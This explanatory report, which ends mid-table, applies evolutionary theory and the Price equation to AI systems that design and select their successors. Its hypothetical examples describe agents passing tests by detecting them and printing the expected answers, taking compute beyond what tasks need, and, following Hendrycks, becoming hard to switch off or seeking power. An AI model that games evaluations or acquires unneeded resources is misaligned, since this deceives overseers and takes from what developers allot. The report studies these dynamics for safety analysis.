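# Selection for resource acquisition among AI systems designed by earlier AI systems

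## How AI systems come to design and select their successors

AI developers increasingly use existing AI systems to build new ones. Models write training code, generate training data, run experiments and, in some research projects, rewrite the software that surrounds them. A *successor* is an AI system that an earlier AI system fully or partly designed or trained. Developers discard some successors and copy, sell or build upon others. When they do this repeatedly, the traits of later systems depend partly on what people set out to build and partly on which earlier systems developers kept. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) expects a form of evolution to emerge from this process. If so, biologists' tools for studying evolution also apply to AI, although researchers disagree about how far.

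### The design loop

An AI system proposes candidate successors, and an *evaluator*, which may be a set of tests, a person or another model, scores them. A *retention rule* then determines which candidates the developer keeps, copies or allows to design further successors, and those candidates make the next round of proposals.

Suppose a coding agent (a language model with tools for reading and editing software) writes four modified versions of itself, A to D. The evaluator gives each version the same 100 programming tasks. The developer has resources for four design runs in the next round, and the retention rule gives two to each of the two highest scorers.

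| Candidate | Tasks passed | Passed by a trick | Compute hours taken beyond need | Design runs next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 55 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| D | 70 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

C passed ten tasks by detecting the tests and printing the expected answers. This is *evaluator gaming*, which means raising a score by influencing or exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the task better. Without those ten passes, C would have scored 50 and lost its place to B. D took four more hours of computing time than it needed, which the developer could confirm by rerunning D with four hours fewer and getting the same 70 passes. If D does this regularly, it has a disposition to *resource seeking*, or obtaining more compute, money, data or access than the assigned task needs.

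The retention rule depended only on the score, so it kept both traits. If each successor resembles its parent, the average amount of unneeded compute rises from one hour per system to two without anyone having to intend it.

### Fitness and resource seeking

A system's *fitness* is how much it contributes to the next generation, as copies, descendants or design budget. C and D each have a fitness of two design runs, while A and B have a fitness of zero. Fitness is not a measure of moral or practical worth.

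Harris defines fitness as the computing resources that humans choose to allot to a program's descendants. This makes "selection favors resource acquisition" true by definition, because being selected means receiving resources. The claim would hold even for a population of programs that used no more resources than they needed.

A *trait* is a measurable property that can differ between candidates. One such trait is a disposition to take more resources than the task needs, and the claim that it will spread could be false. A developer might give every design run to a candidate that never used a spare minute, or might drop D after discovering the four hours. Whether resource seeking raises fitness is an empirical question, and the answer can differ between retention rules. The link is strongest where a system can spend the resources it takes on its own successors, because it can then turn those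 resources into successors without a human decision.

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, points out that the term "selfish genes" can cause a similar confusion. The genes of cocker spaniels are also selfish in the metaphorical sense, since they persist because breeders like floppy ears and fluffy fur, but that doesn't mean the dogs are selfish.

Distinguishing fitness from resource seeking leaves open which traits spread when developers retain successors for their performance, and which other rules for choosing successors would change the answer.

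### Three forms of the loop

The most literal version of the loop is an agent that edits its own code. *The View from Nowhere* (2026) describes evolving coding agents as modifying their *harness*, the software around the model, while leaving the model's parameters fixed. The edits can be mundane. *From 0-to-1 to 1-to-N* (Li, Li and Li, 2026) lists examples such as viewing only the relevant lines of a file, or summarizing the conversation when it grows too long for the model.

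Li and colleagues count a system as designing itself when it meets four criteria. First, people can inspect and modify the target system. Second, an AI-driven process proposes the changes, rather than random perturbation or human patches. Third, performance on an external task influences which descendants survive. Fourth, the survivors can serve as starting points for later rounds. Li and colleagues would treat a change to the number of retries as weak evidence of self-design, and a new way of editing files as stronger evidence.

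Humans still control much of this process. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the system that fits the four criteria most closely, people supplied the first agent, the benchmark and the rule for choosing parents, while the agents read their own test logs and wrote the changes. *DarwinX* (2026), from Salesforce AI Research, notes that self-editing agents share the same inner loop and differ in the selection process around it. According to the survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), existing self-improving agents generally depend on an evaluation standard staying valid as the agent improves, but a newer system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, evolves the evaluators alongside the agents.

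In another form of this loop, AI companies use their current models to help train the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude, the company's model, wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged as of May 2026. In one research project, Claude-powered agents designed every experiment on an open problem in AI safety, though humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic states that no system can yet design its successor fully autonomously. However, AP (2026) reported an outside assessment that development at Anthropic was about twice as fast as a year earlier.

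AI systems can shape their successors through training data as well as code. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, consider it plausible that AI systems already create or curate better training data for the next generation. On a small scale, *DARWIN* (2026) has parent models rewrite one another's training code, in place of the random mutations of an ordinary genetic algorithm.

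When a company trains AI models, people and models share the design work, and the company allocates the compute. People set the goals and do much of the judging. But an automated Claude reviewer checks proposed changes before they enter Anthropic's codebase, so the same family of models that writes the code now does some of the judging.

The loop also runs through markets, where no laboratory controls it. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) observes that suppliers keep improving products that sell, and that competitors imitate them. In one of his examples, Microsoft issued the final version of Internet Explorer in 2022 and shifted its focus to Edge, which shares its underlying technology with Google's Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product. Companies and their AI tools design AI systems, and customers choose among them by buying. Revenue then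 helps to determine who can pay for more compute. No single person sets the rule for which systems are kept, and Boudry and Friederich accept that market competition can produce outcomes that none of the participants intended.

Biologists call evolution *domestication* when humans control which individuals reproduce. Boudry and Friederich classify AI systems to date as domesticated by that criterion, since people decide which ones to develop and release. They add that domesticated systems are not necessarily safe, because breeders have selected some dogs for aggression and a military could do the same with weapons. Systems that copied themselves without human supervision would have "gone feral".

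### The conditions for natural selection

Does any of this amount to natural selection? The usual test comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gives three conditions:

1. Variation: individuals differ in form, physiology or behavior.
2. Differential reproduction: different variants survive and reproduce at different rates.
3. Heredity: the contributions of parents and offspring to future generations correlate, so that fitness itself is heritable.

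Lewontin deliberately specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so his conditions cover cultural transmission as well as genes. He also says that selection does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in a surplus of nutrient broth undergo selection if one divides faster. By the same reasoning, one type of AI system can become more common than another even when both have plenty of compute.

| Form of the loop | Variation | Heredity | Differential reproduction |
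|---|---|---|---|
| Self-editing agents | Edited versions of an agent | Each version starts from its parent's code | A rule picks the next parents |
| Models that help train models | Rival training runs, datasets and code changes | Developers reuse code, data and architectures | Developers build on some candidates and drop others |
| Spread through markets | Rival products | New versions and imitation | Sales and adoption |

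All three forms pass, but some of the entries are less certain than others. Among self-editing agents, the fixed model limits what can vary. A tendency in the model's parameters is present in A, B, C and D alike, so a retention rule can make it more or less common only by favoring a harness that brings it out or suppresses it.

Hendrycks argues that AI models inherit traits even when a company trains each one from scratch, because developers reuse effective architectures, datasets and training environments, which shape the new model. This reuse does establish resemblance between models, but not the correlation in fitness that Lewontin requires, since a dataset that helped one model succeed may do little for the next. The strength of inheritance therefore has to be measured separately for each trait.

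Companies borrow from competitors, which biologists would call horizontal transmission, as well as from their own earlier products. Boudry and Friederich argue that such borrowing tangles the lines of descent until natural selection "loses traction" as an explanation. Hendrycks replies in effect that retention needs only similarity between successive versions, not reproduction. Both points seem right. Borrowing makes it hard to say which *lineage* (a system and all its descendants) is winning, but it does not stop a trait from spreading, since rivals can copy it.

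Philosophers of biology have also disputed the conditions themselves. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) offers two new formulations of the three-part summary, and *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (Earnshaw-Whyte, 2012) argues that selection does not require heredity. The coding example shows why someone might agree, since the rule had selected C and D before anyone knew what their successors would be like. But if those successors did not resemble their parents, D's four surplus hours would disappear with D. A trait needs heredity to spread by selection over many rounds, whether or not a single round without heredity counts as selection.

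Boudry and Friederich stress that the conditions are minimal and do not specify where variation comes from or what does the selecting. Both wild wolves and dogs bred in a kennel meet them.

### Directed design and random mutation

AI systems differ from organisms most in how they vary between generations. Harris notes that mutations in DNA are small, random and approximately reversible, whereas an advanced AI system might design a successor that has little in common with it. Random changes would be very unlikely to find such a design. Harris puts the number of possible programs that fit in one terabyte at about 7 followed by 2.4 trillion zeros, and nearly all of them would crash or run forever without result. He therefore replaces the biologist's random walk with a branching tree of designs, in which a population never returns to a program it has left.

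In his model, humans set the fitness function, which fixes how much compute each program's descendants receive. Humans do not control the probability that one program proposes another, because the first program's code determines it. They can only decline to run the proposed program.

Random changes that raise a trait as often and as far as they lower it cancel on average, so only selection moves the population. Directed changes can shift the average without selection. If C and D both write successors that reserve one more hour of compute than their parents did, average consumption rises by an hour in the next round even if the developer picks parents by lottery. Directed design can also lower the trait, for instance if the agents follow an instruction to write successors that use less compute. Boudry and Friederich regard intelligent control over selection as more consequential than intelligent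 control over variation. That is plausible where the selector can observe the trait, but less reassuring for traits like C's trick, which the evaluator counted as success.

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, work out what directed search does to the speed of evolution. In their model each individual chooses action *a* with probability *f*, and action *b* otherwise. In every generation the environment rewards *a* with probability *p*, and *b* otherwise. Individuals that chose the rewarded action leave *m* offspring, and the rest leave none. The expected logarithmic growth of a lineage is

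log *m* + *p* log *f* + (1 − *p*) log(1 − *f*),

which is highest when *f* equals *p*. A lineage that behaves otherwise loses

*p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

per generation, a quantity that they call growth regret. With *p* = 0.7, a lineage stuck at *f* = 0.5 has a regret of about 0.08, so it typically falls about 8% further behind the best possible lineage in each generation.

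Under Darwinian evolution, *f* never changes within a lineage, so the population improves only as better lineages crowd out worse ones, which can take arbitrarily long if good lineages are rare at the start. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn and pass on what they learned. Under agent-directed evolution, Lo and Zhao's term, individuals also generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best for further learning. When learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution adapts fastest and Darwinian evolution slowest, and generating more variants always speeds up adaptation.

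The speed is useful only if the evaluator has the right target. Lo and Zhao prove that if the target is wrong, growth regret does not vanish, and extra variants only bring the population to the wrong behavior sooner. Suppose, in the example above, that the evaluator rewards closeness to 0.9 although the true optimum is 0.7. A population that moves gradually from 0.5 to 0.9 passes through the optimum and ends with a regret of about 0.15, nearly twice its starting regret, even though its measured score improves throughout. In this model, natural selection on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though the correction may be slow.

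## The Price equation for one round of successor selection

Retention and redesign can each change the average value of a trait in a population of AI systems during one round of the design loop. The Price equation separates these two effects for any numerical trait.

Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, introduced the equation to track the frequency of a gene, but noted that it also covers selection that doesn't involve genes. In one of his examples, students' chances of passing a course vary with their IQ. If nobody's IQ changes during the course, a single term gives the difference in mean IQ between the students who enter and those who pass. If IQs do change, the equation needs a second term. For AI systems, being retained corresponds to passing the course, and being redesigned corresponds to a change in IQ during it.

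### Deriving the equation

At the start of a round, each type of AI system makes up a share *q* of the population. It has a fitness *w* and a trait value *z*, such as the fraction of a compute pool that it tries to claim. Its successors have an average trait value of *z* + Δ*z*, where Δ*z* is the difference introduced by the design process. *W* is the mean fitness of the population, *Z* is its mean trait value, and E( ) is an average over the current population.

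A type with twice the mean fitness doubles its share. In general, a type's share of the next generation is

*q* × *w*/*W*.

The new mean trait is the sum, over all types, of this share multiplied by the trait value of the successors:

new *Z* = sum of (*q* × *w*/*W*) × (*z* + Δ*z*) = E(*wz*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*.

Subtracting the old mean, and writing it as *WZ*/*W* so that everything has the same denominator, gives the change:

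Δ*Z* = [E(*wz*) − *WZ*]/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*.

The expression in square brackets is the covariance of fitness and the trait. It is positive if systems with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness, and negative if they tend to have lower fitness. This gives the Price equation:

Δ*Z* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*.

Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the two parts selection and transmission. The *selection term*, Cov(*w*, *z*)/*W*, is how far the mean would move if every successor were an exact copy of its parent. The *transmission term*, E(*w*Δ*z*)/*W*, is the average difference between successors and the systems that designed them. This average counts each successor once, so a change that a system makes to its successors has more weight if it designs many of them.

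*Causal attribution by the chain rule* (Frank, 2026) derives the same equation from the product rule of calculus. A mean is the sum of each trait value multiplied by its share. It can change because the shares change while the values stay fixed, which is selection, or because the values change, which is transmission. Frank points out that economists divide the wage gap between two groups in the same way. One part comes from differences in characteristics such as education, and the other from differences in how much people with the same education earn.

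The derivation assigns every successor to exactly one parent. Gardner notes that it extends to sexual reproduction if one counts successful gametes instead of offspring. An AI successor that combines code from two systems needs a similar convention, such as crediting half of it to each. A system that people build from scratch has no parent in the population, so its effect on the mean has to be accounted for separately.

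### Four candidates and a shared compute pool

Suppose that four equally common candidates, K to N, draw on one pool of compute. The trait is the fraction of the pool that each tries to claim. These fractions add up to 120%, so the candidates cannot all succeed. Suppose also that candidates that try to claim more have higher fitness, for whatever reason.

| Candidate | Fraction claimed (*z*) | Fitness (*w*) | *w* × *z* | Share of next generation |
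|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 15% |
| L | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 20% |
| M | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.48 | 30% |
| N | 0.6 | 1.4 | 0.84 | 35% |
| Mean | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.37 | |

Mean fitness *W* is 1, so dividing by it makes no difference. The mean of *wz* is 0.37, and subtracting the product of the two means, 1 × 0.30, leaves a covariance of 0.07. If successors copy their parents exactly, the mean claim rises from 0.30 to 0.37. It rises even though no system changes its behavior, because M and N leave more successors than K and L, increasing their types' combined share of the population from 50% to 65%. A different retention rule would change the fitness column and therefore the selection term.

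The designers of the successors, whether people or AI systems, can add to this change or reverse it.

| What happens between parent and successor | Selection term | Transmission term | New mean claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | +0.07 | 0 | 0.37 |
| Designers remove 0.10 from each successor | +0.07 | −0.10 | 0.27 |
| Designers remove 0.07 | +0.07 | −0.07 | 0.30 |
| Designers add 0.05 | +0.07 | +0.05 | 0.42 |

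Removing 0.07 breaks even. A developer who corrects successors by less than that will see the average claim grow despite the corrections.

Taking 0.10 from K's successors would leave them with a claim of −0.10, which makes sense only if a system can return part of its allotment to the pool. If claims stop at zero, K's successors stay at zero, the transmission term shrinks to −0.085, and the mean ends at 0.285. The change is small because K's successors are only 15% of the next generation. By the same weighting, a developer with time to correct only one type should choose N, since taking 0.10 from N's successors alone lowers the mean by 0.035.

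Transmission can also weaken the effect of selection without anyone intending it. Plant and animal breeders predict the response to selection with the breeder's equation, response = *h*² × *S*. Rogers (2023), in *Response to Natural Selection on a Quantitative Character*, shows that *S*, the selected parents' mean minus the whole population's mean, is the covariance of the trait with relative fitness (*w*/*W*). The heritability *h*² is the fraction of this difference that reappears in the offspring. With a heritability of 0.5, the mean claim would rise by only 0.035. In the Price equation, the selection term is still +0.07, but the transmission term is −0.035 because the successors of large claimants fall halfway back toward the average. With a heritability of zero, the two terms cancel and the mean stays at 0.30.

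### Fisher's theorem and large redesigns

The trait can be any number, including fitness itself. Setting *z* equal to *w* turns the covariance into the variance of fitness. If successors also inherit their parents' fitness exactly, the transmission term disappears, leaving

Δ*W* = Var(*w*)/*W*.

A variance cannot be negative, so under these conditions mean fitness never falls. Harris derives this result as a version of Ronald Fisher's 1930 fundamental theorem of natural selection. The variance of fitness among the four candidates is 0.10, so mean fitness would rise from 1.0 to 1.1.

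Fisher compared his theorem to the second law of thermodynamics, but many geneticists concluded that it held only under very special conditions. Price (1972), in *Fisher's 'fundamental theorem' made clear*, argued that they had misread Fisher. They took the theorem to describe the total change in mean fitness, when Fisher meant only the part that natural selection causes through the additive effects of genes. Fisher assigned everything else, including climate, crowding, other species and interactions between genes, to changes in the environment, which alter what counts as fitness. Price therefore concluded that selection always improves a species' fitness for the conditions of an instant earlier, but that mean fitness by any fixed standard is about as likely to fall as to rise.

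If each type kept its fitness, the next generation would produce 10% more successors than it had systems. The compute pool can support only a constant number of systems, so every type's fitness must fall by about 9%. That fall enters the Price equation as a transmission term of −0.10, which exactly cancels the gain from selection. Mean fitness stays the same, even though selection has made large claimants more common. A developer who replaces an old benchmark with a harder one raises the standard in a similar way.

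Large redesigns undermine the theorem even when the standard of fitness stays the same. Harris shows that the theorem guarantees rising fitness only if mutation is negligible. In biology, most mutations that affect fitness reduce it, so selection raises mean fitness while mutation lowers it. Directed redesign can raise or lower fitness by far more than a typical mutation. Suppose selection among K to N would raise mean fitness by 0.10 and each successor's fitness is 0.30 below its parent's. Mean fitness then falls from 1.0 to 0.8. If redesign instead adds 0.50, mean fitness rises to 1.6, but selection accounts for only a sixth of the gain.

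In an extreme case that Harris gives, each program designs exactly one successor. The population never contains more than one type, so the variance of fitness is zero and selection has no effect. Fitness can still change in any way from one program to the next, and can even decline to zero. Harris suggests that a capable system might design a worse one because a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step toward later success. He therefore judges long-run success by a *lineage exponent*, which reflects a system's later descendants as well as its immediate fitness.

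Even when redesign has such large effects, it takes very little selection to shift a single trait. In the four-candidate round, the shares change by less than a tenth of a bit, measured as relative entropy, and the mean claim still rises by almost a quarter. There is good reason to doubt, however, that selection explains most of the complexity of a designed system. *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* argues that people supply a company with complex designs containing a thousand bits of information, while whether it goes bankrupt adds only a handful more.

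### Traits that nobody selects for

The selection term has another form that helps to explain where it comes from. When mean fitness is 1, as it is here,

Cov(*w*, *z*) = *β* × Var(*z*),

where *β* is the slope of the straight line that best fits a plot of fitness against the trait. Biologists call this slope a *selection gradient*. The claims of the four candidates have a variance of 0.05, so the gradient is 0.07/0.05 = 1.4. On average, a candidate that claims an extra tenth of the pool has 0.14 more fitness.

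The selection term equals the slope multiplied by the variance even when the line fits poorly. In the example, the line passes through fitness values of 0.58, 0.86, 1.14 and 1.42, missing every candidate slightly, but the product is still exactly 0.07. Gardner stresses that the equation does not assume a linear relation between trait and fitness. The selection term is zero if the line is flat or the trait does not vary. If all four candidates claimed 0.30, no retention rule could change the mean by selection in that round.

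The gradient can be steep even if nobody wants large claims. Suppose the developer ignores claims and allots the design budget in proportion to each candidate's score on 100 tasks. If K, L, M and N score 30, 40, 60 and 70, dividing by the average score of 50 gives the same fitness values as before (0.6, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.4). The mean claim still rises by 0.07 through what biologists call *indirect selection*, because the high scorers also make large claims.

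In 1983 the biologists Russell Lande and Stevan Arnold showed how to separate direct from indirect selection by regressing fitness on all the measured traits at once, a method Rogers summarizes. Each coefficient gives the association between one trait and fitness with the other measured traits held fixed. Here the coefficient on the score is 0.02 per task and the coefficient on the claim is zero, so the gradient of 1.4 comes entirely from the claim's association with the score. Candidates pass seven more tasks, on average, for each extra tenth of the pool that they claim. This corresponds to a fitness difference of 7 × 0.02 = 0.14 per tenth, or 1.4 for the whole pool.

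A textbook supplement, CSHL Press' *Selection on Multiple Traits*, applies the method to finches on Daphne Major in the Galápagos. During a drought in 1977, the birds ate the small seeds first, and most of them died as only larger seeds remained. The survivors were larger than the original population in every trait researchers measured. The regression, however, showed direct selection mainly for heavier birds and deeper beaks. It showed no evidence of selection on beak length, which may have increased only because it correlated with the other traits. Unmeasured traits could have produced the same pattern, as they always can with this method, but independent evidence showed that birds with deeper beaks could crack larger seeds.

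In the earlier coding example, C's trick was under direct selection because it raised the score, while D's unneeded hours spread by indirect selection because D was also the best at the tasks.

For K to N, the regression cannot show which of these cases applies. N may score 70 because it takes so much compute. Claiming compute would then raise fitness by raising the score, and a regression that holds the score fixed would hide the effect. Or N may be a more persistent agent, which leads it both to solve more tasks and to reserve more machines. Its large claim would then contribute nothing to its fitness. Both explanations fit the table, so the developer would have to rerun N with less compute to tell them apart. Frank notes generally that a regression of this kind only describes the data. To make a causal claim, the analyst must specify what would change and what would stay fixed.

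Score and claim have a correlation of 0.99 among the four candidates, so with a little noise in the fitness values, no one could estimate the two coefficients separately with any confidence. A developer who wanted to separate them would need more candidates, including some that scored well with small claims.

The effect of indirect selection lasts into the next generation only if successors inherit the link between the traits. CSHL Press distinguishes the correlation of traits among living individuals, which determines the change within a generation, from their genetic correlation, which determines how much of that change the offspring inherit. Suppose N's large claim came from a configuration file that the developer resets for every new system. N's successors would then inherit its skill but not its large claim. But if the same inherited code both solved tasks and reserved compute, the two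 traits would spread together.

### Is the equation more than bookkeeping?

Critics object that the Price equation is empty because every step in its derivation rearranges definitions, so no observation could contradict it. Gardner reports that the economist Matthijs van Veelen and his coauthors likened the equation to a football joke in which a player explains that his team will win the next match by scoring more goals than the other side.

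Gardner accepts that the equation predicts nothing without a more specific model, but replies that the footballer's answer is useful to a child who has never seen the game, because it explains what winning is. In the same way, the equation defines selection for any population, which a model of a particular case cannot do.

*The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that the equation's generality makes its terms meaningless, except in cases such as simple linear models. In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) demonstrates the problem with a simulation. He created 27,500 parents with trait values spread evenly from 0 to 1 and gave each an expected number of offspring equal to 1 plus the square of its trait value, so the true relation had no linear term. A straight-line fit still produced a slope of 0.984, and the Price equation with that slope was exactly true.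 When he added a quadratic term to the fit, the linear coefficient was 0.040 and the quadratic coefficient was 0.944, close to the true values of 0 and 1.

The straight-line slope also depends on which parents are present. Under the same rule, a population spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 would have a slope of 0.2, and one spread evenly between 0.8 and 1 would have a slope of 1.8. Van Veelen treats this instability as a sign that the statistical model is wrong, and recommends using ordinary statistical tests to choose the model. The compute pool's gradient of 1.4 therefore describes candidates that claim between 0 and 0.6, and is not evidence about a future system that tries to claim 0.9.

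The gradient also does not determine what happens in the next round. If all four types kept their fitness and copied themselves exactly, the selection term would fall from 0.07 to about 0.057 in the second round because the shares have changed. If large claimants began to interfere with one another, the term could be negative. Forecasting several rounds ahead requires a model of how fitness depends on the trait and on the rest of the population, which the Price equation does not supply.

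Price wrote that recognizing the covariance in his equation was "of no advantage" for numerical calculation, but of much advantage for evolutionary reasoning. He suggested testing an explanation, such as a theory of why deer shed their antlers every year, by imagining a plot of fitness against the trait and considering whether the theory really implies a slope. If it does not, the theory is probably wrong. The same test can be applied to the claim that AI systems will come to seek resources. Someone who makes this claim should be able to explain why, under a particular retention rule, systems that take more than they need would leave more successors.

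The equation also helps diagnose why the mean claim changed. An auditor who knows only that the mean fell from 0.30 to 0.27 cannot tell whether the retention rule discourages large claims. The fall could consist of +0.07 from selection and −0.10 from careful redesign, in which case the mean would start to climb as soon as the designers stopped making corrections. Similarly, a rise from 0.30 to 0.37 could come entirely from selection, or from a lottery among the candidates followed by designs that each claim 0.07 more. Changing the retention rule would help only in the first case.

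To tell these cases apart, the auditor needs the trait value of every candidate (including those the developer dropped), the number of successors or amount of design budget each received, and the difference between each successor and its parent. An outsider who can examine only released systems cannot calculate the covariance, because it also depends on the dropped candidates.

Even when the records are complete, a candidate might have received a large budget by luck, because the test contained tasks that suited it. With only four candidates and one test, a covariance of 0.07 might be mostly noise. Gardner deals with chance by defining selection in terms of expected fitness, averaged over the possible outcomes, instead of the fitness each parent achieved. A developer could approximate this by repeating the evaluation with fresh tasks and averaging the budgets that the retention rule would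 assign.

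## Arguments over which traits selection will favor

Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will favor selfish and power-seeking AI systems, and much of the later debate responds to that argument.

### Hendrycks's argument from competition

The argument's two main premises are that natural selection tends to produce selfish behavior and that it may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the measures people take to steer that development. If both hold, the most influential AI systems will probably be selfish. Some developers may build altruistic systems, but others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

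Hendrycks calls behavior selfish if it helps a system's own information spread, often at the expense of others, regardless of intent. Male lions that kill cubs fathered by rivals are selfish in this sense, because they leave more cubs of their own. This definition makes the first premise almost true by definition, since even usefulness counts as selfish if it helps a system spread. But the claim that deception, self-preservation and power-seeking help AI systems spread could turn out to be false.

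Several arguments support that claim. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has every option open to a system told "don't break the law", plus some others, so it will do better whenever an undetected violation would help it. If a company wants to drop one of two systems, it will find it easier to drop the one that staff can switch off without disruption and keep the one that has become part of daily operations. A system with more influence and resources will be better at achieving the goals its creator gave it, so more people will adopt it. A system that only appears useful can also spread just as well as a useful one.

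The argument about switching systems off is the strongest of these, because it doesn't require the system to intend anything and applies equally to old business software that people are afraid to replace. The argument about the law depends on how often violations go undetected and how large the penalties are. The argument about power depends on whether extra resources improve performance.

The second premise concerns the people doing the selecting. In Hendrycks's scenario, companies delegate work to AI systems because they are cheaper and faster than employees. People check the output at first, but after months or years without finding problems, companies drop the checks to save money. They give the systems vaguer instructions, access to bank accounts, control over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire. Companies that hold back lose to competitors that delegate more. Once AI systems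 run the development of new ones, people also lose influence over the next generation's traits, and generations may pass in minutes.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that competition already erodes safety. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. DeepMind's later program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, which made it more general but harder to understand. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not anticipated. This history shows developers giving up transparency for performance. It includes no measurement of resource seeking, so it supports the premise about weakening checks much better than the premise about selfish traits.

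Evolution also produces cooperation, and Hendrycks considers whether the same mechanisms would protect people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer, and people might have nothing to offer once AI systems far surpass them. Kin selection favors helping relatives, and AI systems would be more closely related to one another than to humans. Moral reasoning would help only if moral truths exist, reason can find them, they are good for humans, and AI systems act on them. Hendrycks allows that unprecedented economic coordination could prevent the competition on which the argument depends.

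### Cowen's demand for a formal model

The economist Tyler Cowen objected within weeks that such an extreme conclusion needed more than a chain of verbal arguments. In his Marginal Revolution post *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he asked for a formal model of the kind evolutionary biologists and economists routinely use, and named two assumptions it should include.

One argument is that people, at least in the early days, will reproduce and recommend the AI systems that please them. Cowen doubted that most people want ruthless assistants, since few of them try to hire ruthless employees. In the terms of the Price equation, this is an assumption about what determines fitness, and it doesn't settle whether selection will favor resource acquisition. Customers may dislike an assistant that grabs resources, but they may also prefer the assistant that gives the best answers without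 knowing how much compute it used, especially if someone else pays for the compute.

The second assumption is that people can offer AI systems contracts, as an employer does with an employee whose effort is hard to observe. If the employee is indifferent to risk, the employer can let the employee keep all the gains and bear all the losses from extra effort, and the result is as good as if the employer could observe that effort. If the employee dislikes risk, the contract has to provide some insurance, which leads to some shirking. AI systems that shirked completely would lose their investors, and selection would remove them. The assumption holds only for systems that respond to payment.

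To show how incentives misfire, Hendrycks tells of a dog in Paris that received a steak for rescuing a child from the Seine and began pushing children in, and of residents of colonial Delhi who bred cobras to collect a bounty. On Marginal Revolution, Cowen also criticizes these examples, calling them anomalous and the cobra story probably false. His complaint is fair, although AI systems that exploit their scoring rules are better evidence for the same point. Researchers have since built several of the models that Cowen wanted.

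### Why resources might improve performance

*Instrumental convergence* is a general reason to expect resource seeking and performance to go together. It is the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, because money, computing power and continued existence help with almost anything. Stephen Omohundro argued for it in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Boudry and Friederich set it aside as a separate route to dangerous AI, since a capable system could work out that resources are useful without any history of selection. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry calls the idea weak and speculative. But instrumental convergence and selection can combine. If resources help with most tasks, a rule that keeps the best performers will tend to keep the systems that obtain more resources.

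Alexander Turner and coauthors proved a version of the idea in 2021. Their theorems concern an agent in a world with finitely many states, each of which carries a reward. The agent knows how its actions lead from one state to another, and it always chooses the plan with the highest total reward. Suppose that going left leads to a single final state, that going right leads to a junction from which the agent can reach any of three others, and that the agent is patient enough for only the final state to matter. If someone assigns the four rewards at random from the same distribution, each final state is equally likely to be the best. The agent therefore goes right with probability 3/4, because that keeps more options open. Being switched off resembles going left because it leaves only one outcome.

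The general result does not require random rewards. The rewards in any reward function can be shuffled among the states, and each shuffle gives a reward function. If the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left, going right is strictly better under at least as many of these shuffled functions as going left is. Turner and coauthors define the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could obtain from it across many possible goals. Their agents tend to move toward states with more power.

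Real AI systems are not optimal, so in 2022 Turner and Prasad Tadepalli replaced optimality with a weaker condition they called *retargetability*. A decision-maker is retargetable if changing some parameter, such as its goal, can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Suppose an agent can go left to one state or right to any of three, and its goal makes it prefer the left. Swapping the reward of the left state with that of any one of the right states produces a goal under which it prefers the right. Each goal that favors the left corresponds to three that favor the right. The argument also covers an agent that only chooses better outcomes more often than worse ones.

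Both results count possible goals. They do not give the probability that a developer ends up with one of them, because developers do not pick goals at random. A developer who wants the agent to go left can put the highest reward there. The theorems also assume that some actions lead to more options than others, and a developer can sometimes change the environment so that they don't.

Fixed budgets are the clearest case. The earlier candidates K to N tried to claim 0, 20, 40 and 60% of a compute pool and scored 30, 40, 60 and 70 on their tasks. If their scores differed only because of the compute they obtained, they would all score the same, say 50, when the developer gives each the same budget and none can exceed it. Fitness would then have zero covariance with the claim, and the mean claim would stay at 30%. If each attempt by a candidate to claim an extra tenth of the pool also wasted enough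 effort to lower its score by one, the scores would be 50, 48, 46 and 44, and selection would lower the mean claim to about 29%.

A fixed budget cannot remove every correlation between claims and scores. If persistence explains both N's high score and its large claim, N will still win under the limit and the mean claim will still rise to 0.37. The limit also has to cover every resource that raises the score, including data, outside help and access to other computers. Even when the limit reduces the covariance to zero, it only stops the trait from spreading. Candidates that try to claim 60% remain in the population, and selection for large claims can resume as soon as someone lifts the limit.

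### Different motives for the same behavior

So far, this report has described the trait as a pattern of behavior. In the earlier coding example, a developer can see that candidate D took four hours it didn't need but still not know why, and the reason affects what D's successors will do in other situations.

The *behavioral selection model*, a 2025 framework for analyzing which traits selection will favor, treats an AI system's decisions as the product of many internal patterns of computation, which gain or lose influence during training. For example, if a coding agent's reward is the number of tests passed plus a score from another model, training strengthens whatever computations led to rewarded actions, and those computations then influence the agent after deployment. In this model, a motive is fit to the extent that acting on it causes the motive to keep its influence.

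Motives of three classes can be as fit as possible under such a process, and each could explain D's behavior.

| Class of motive | What the system pursues | Why D takes the extra hours | Likely behavior after deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeking | Reward, or its own continued influence | It expects more hours to raise its score | It keeps doing what earns reward or keeps it in use |
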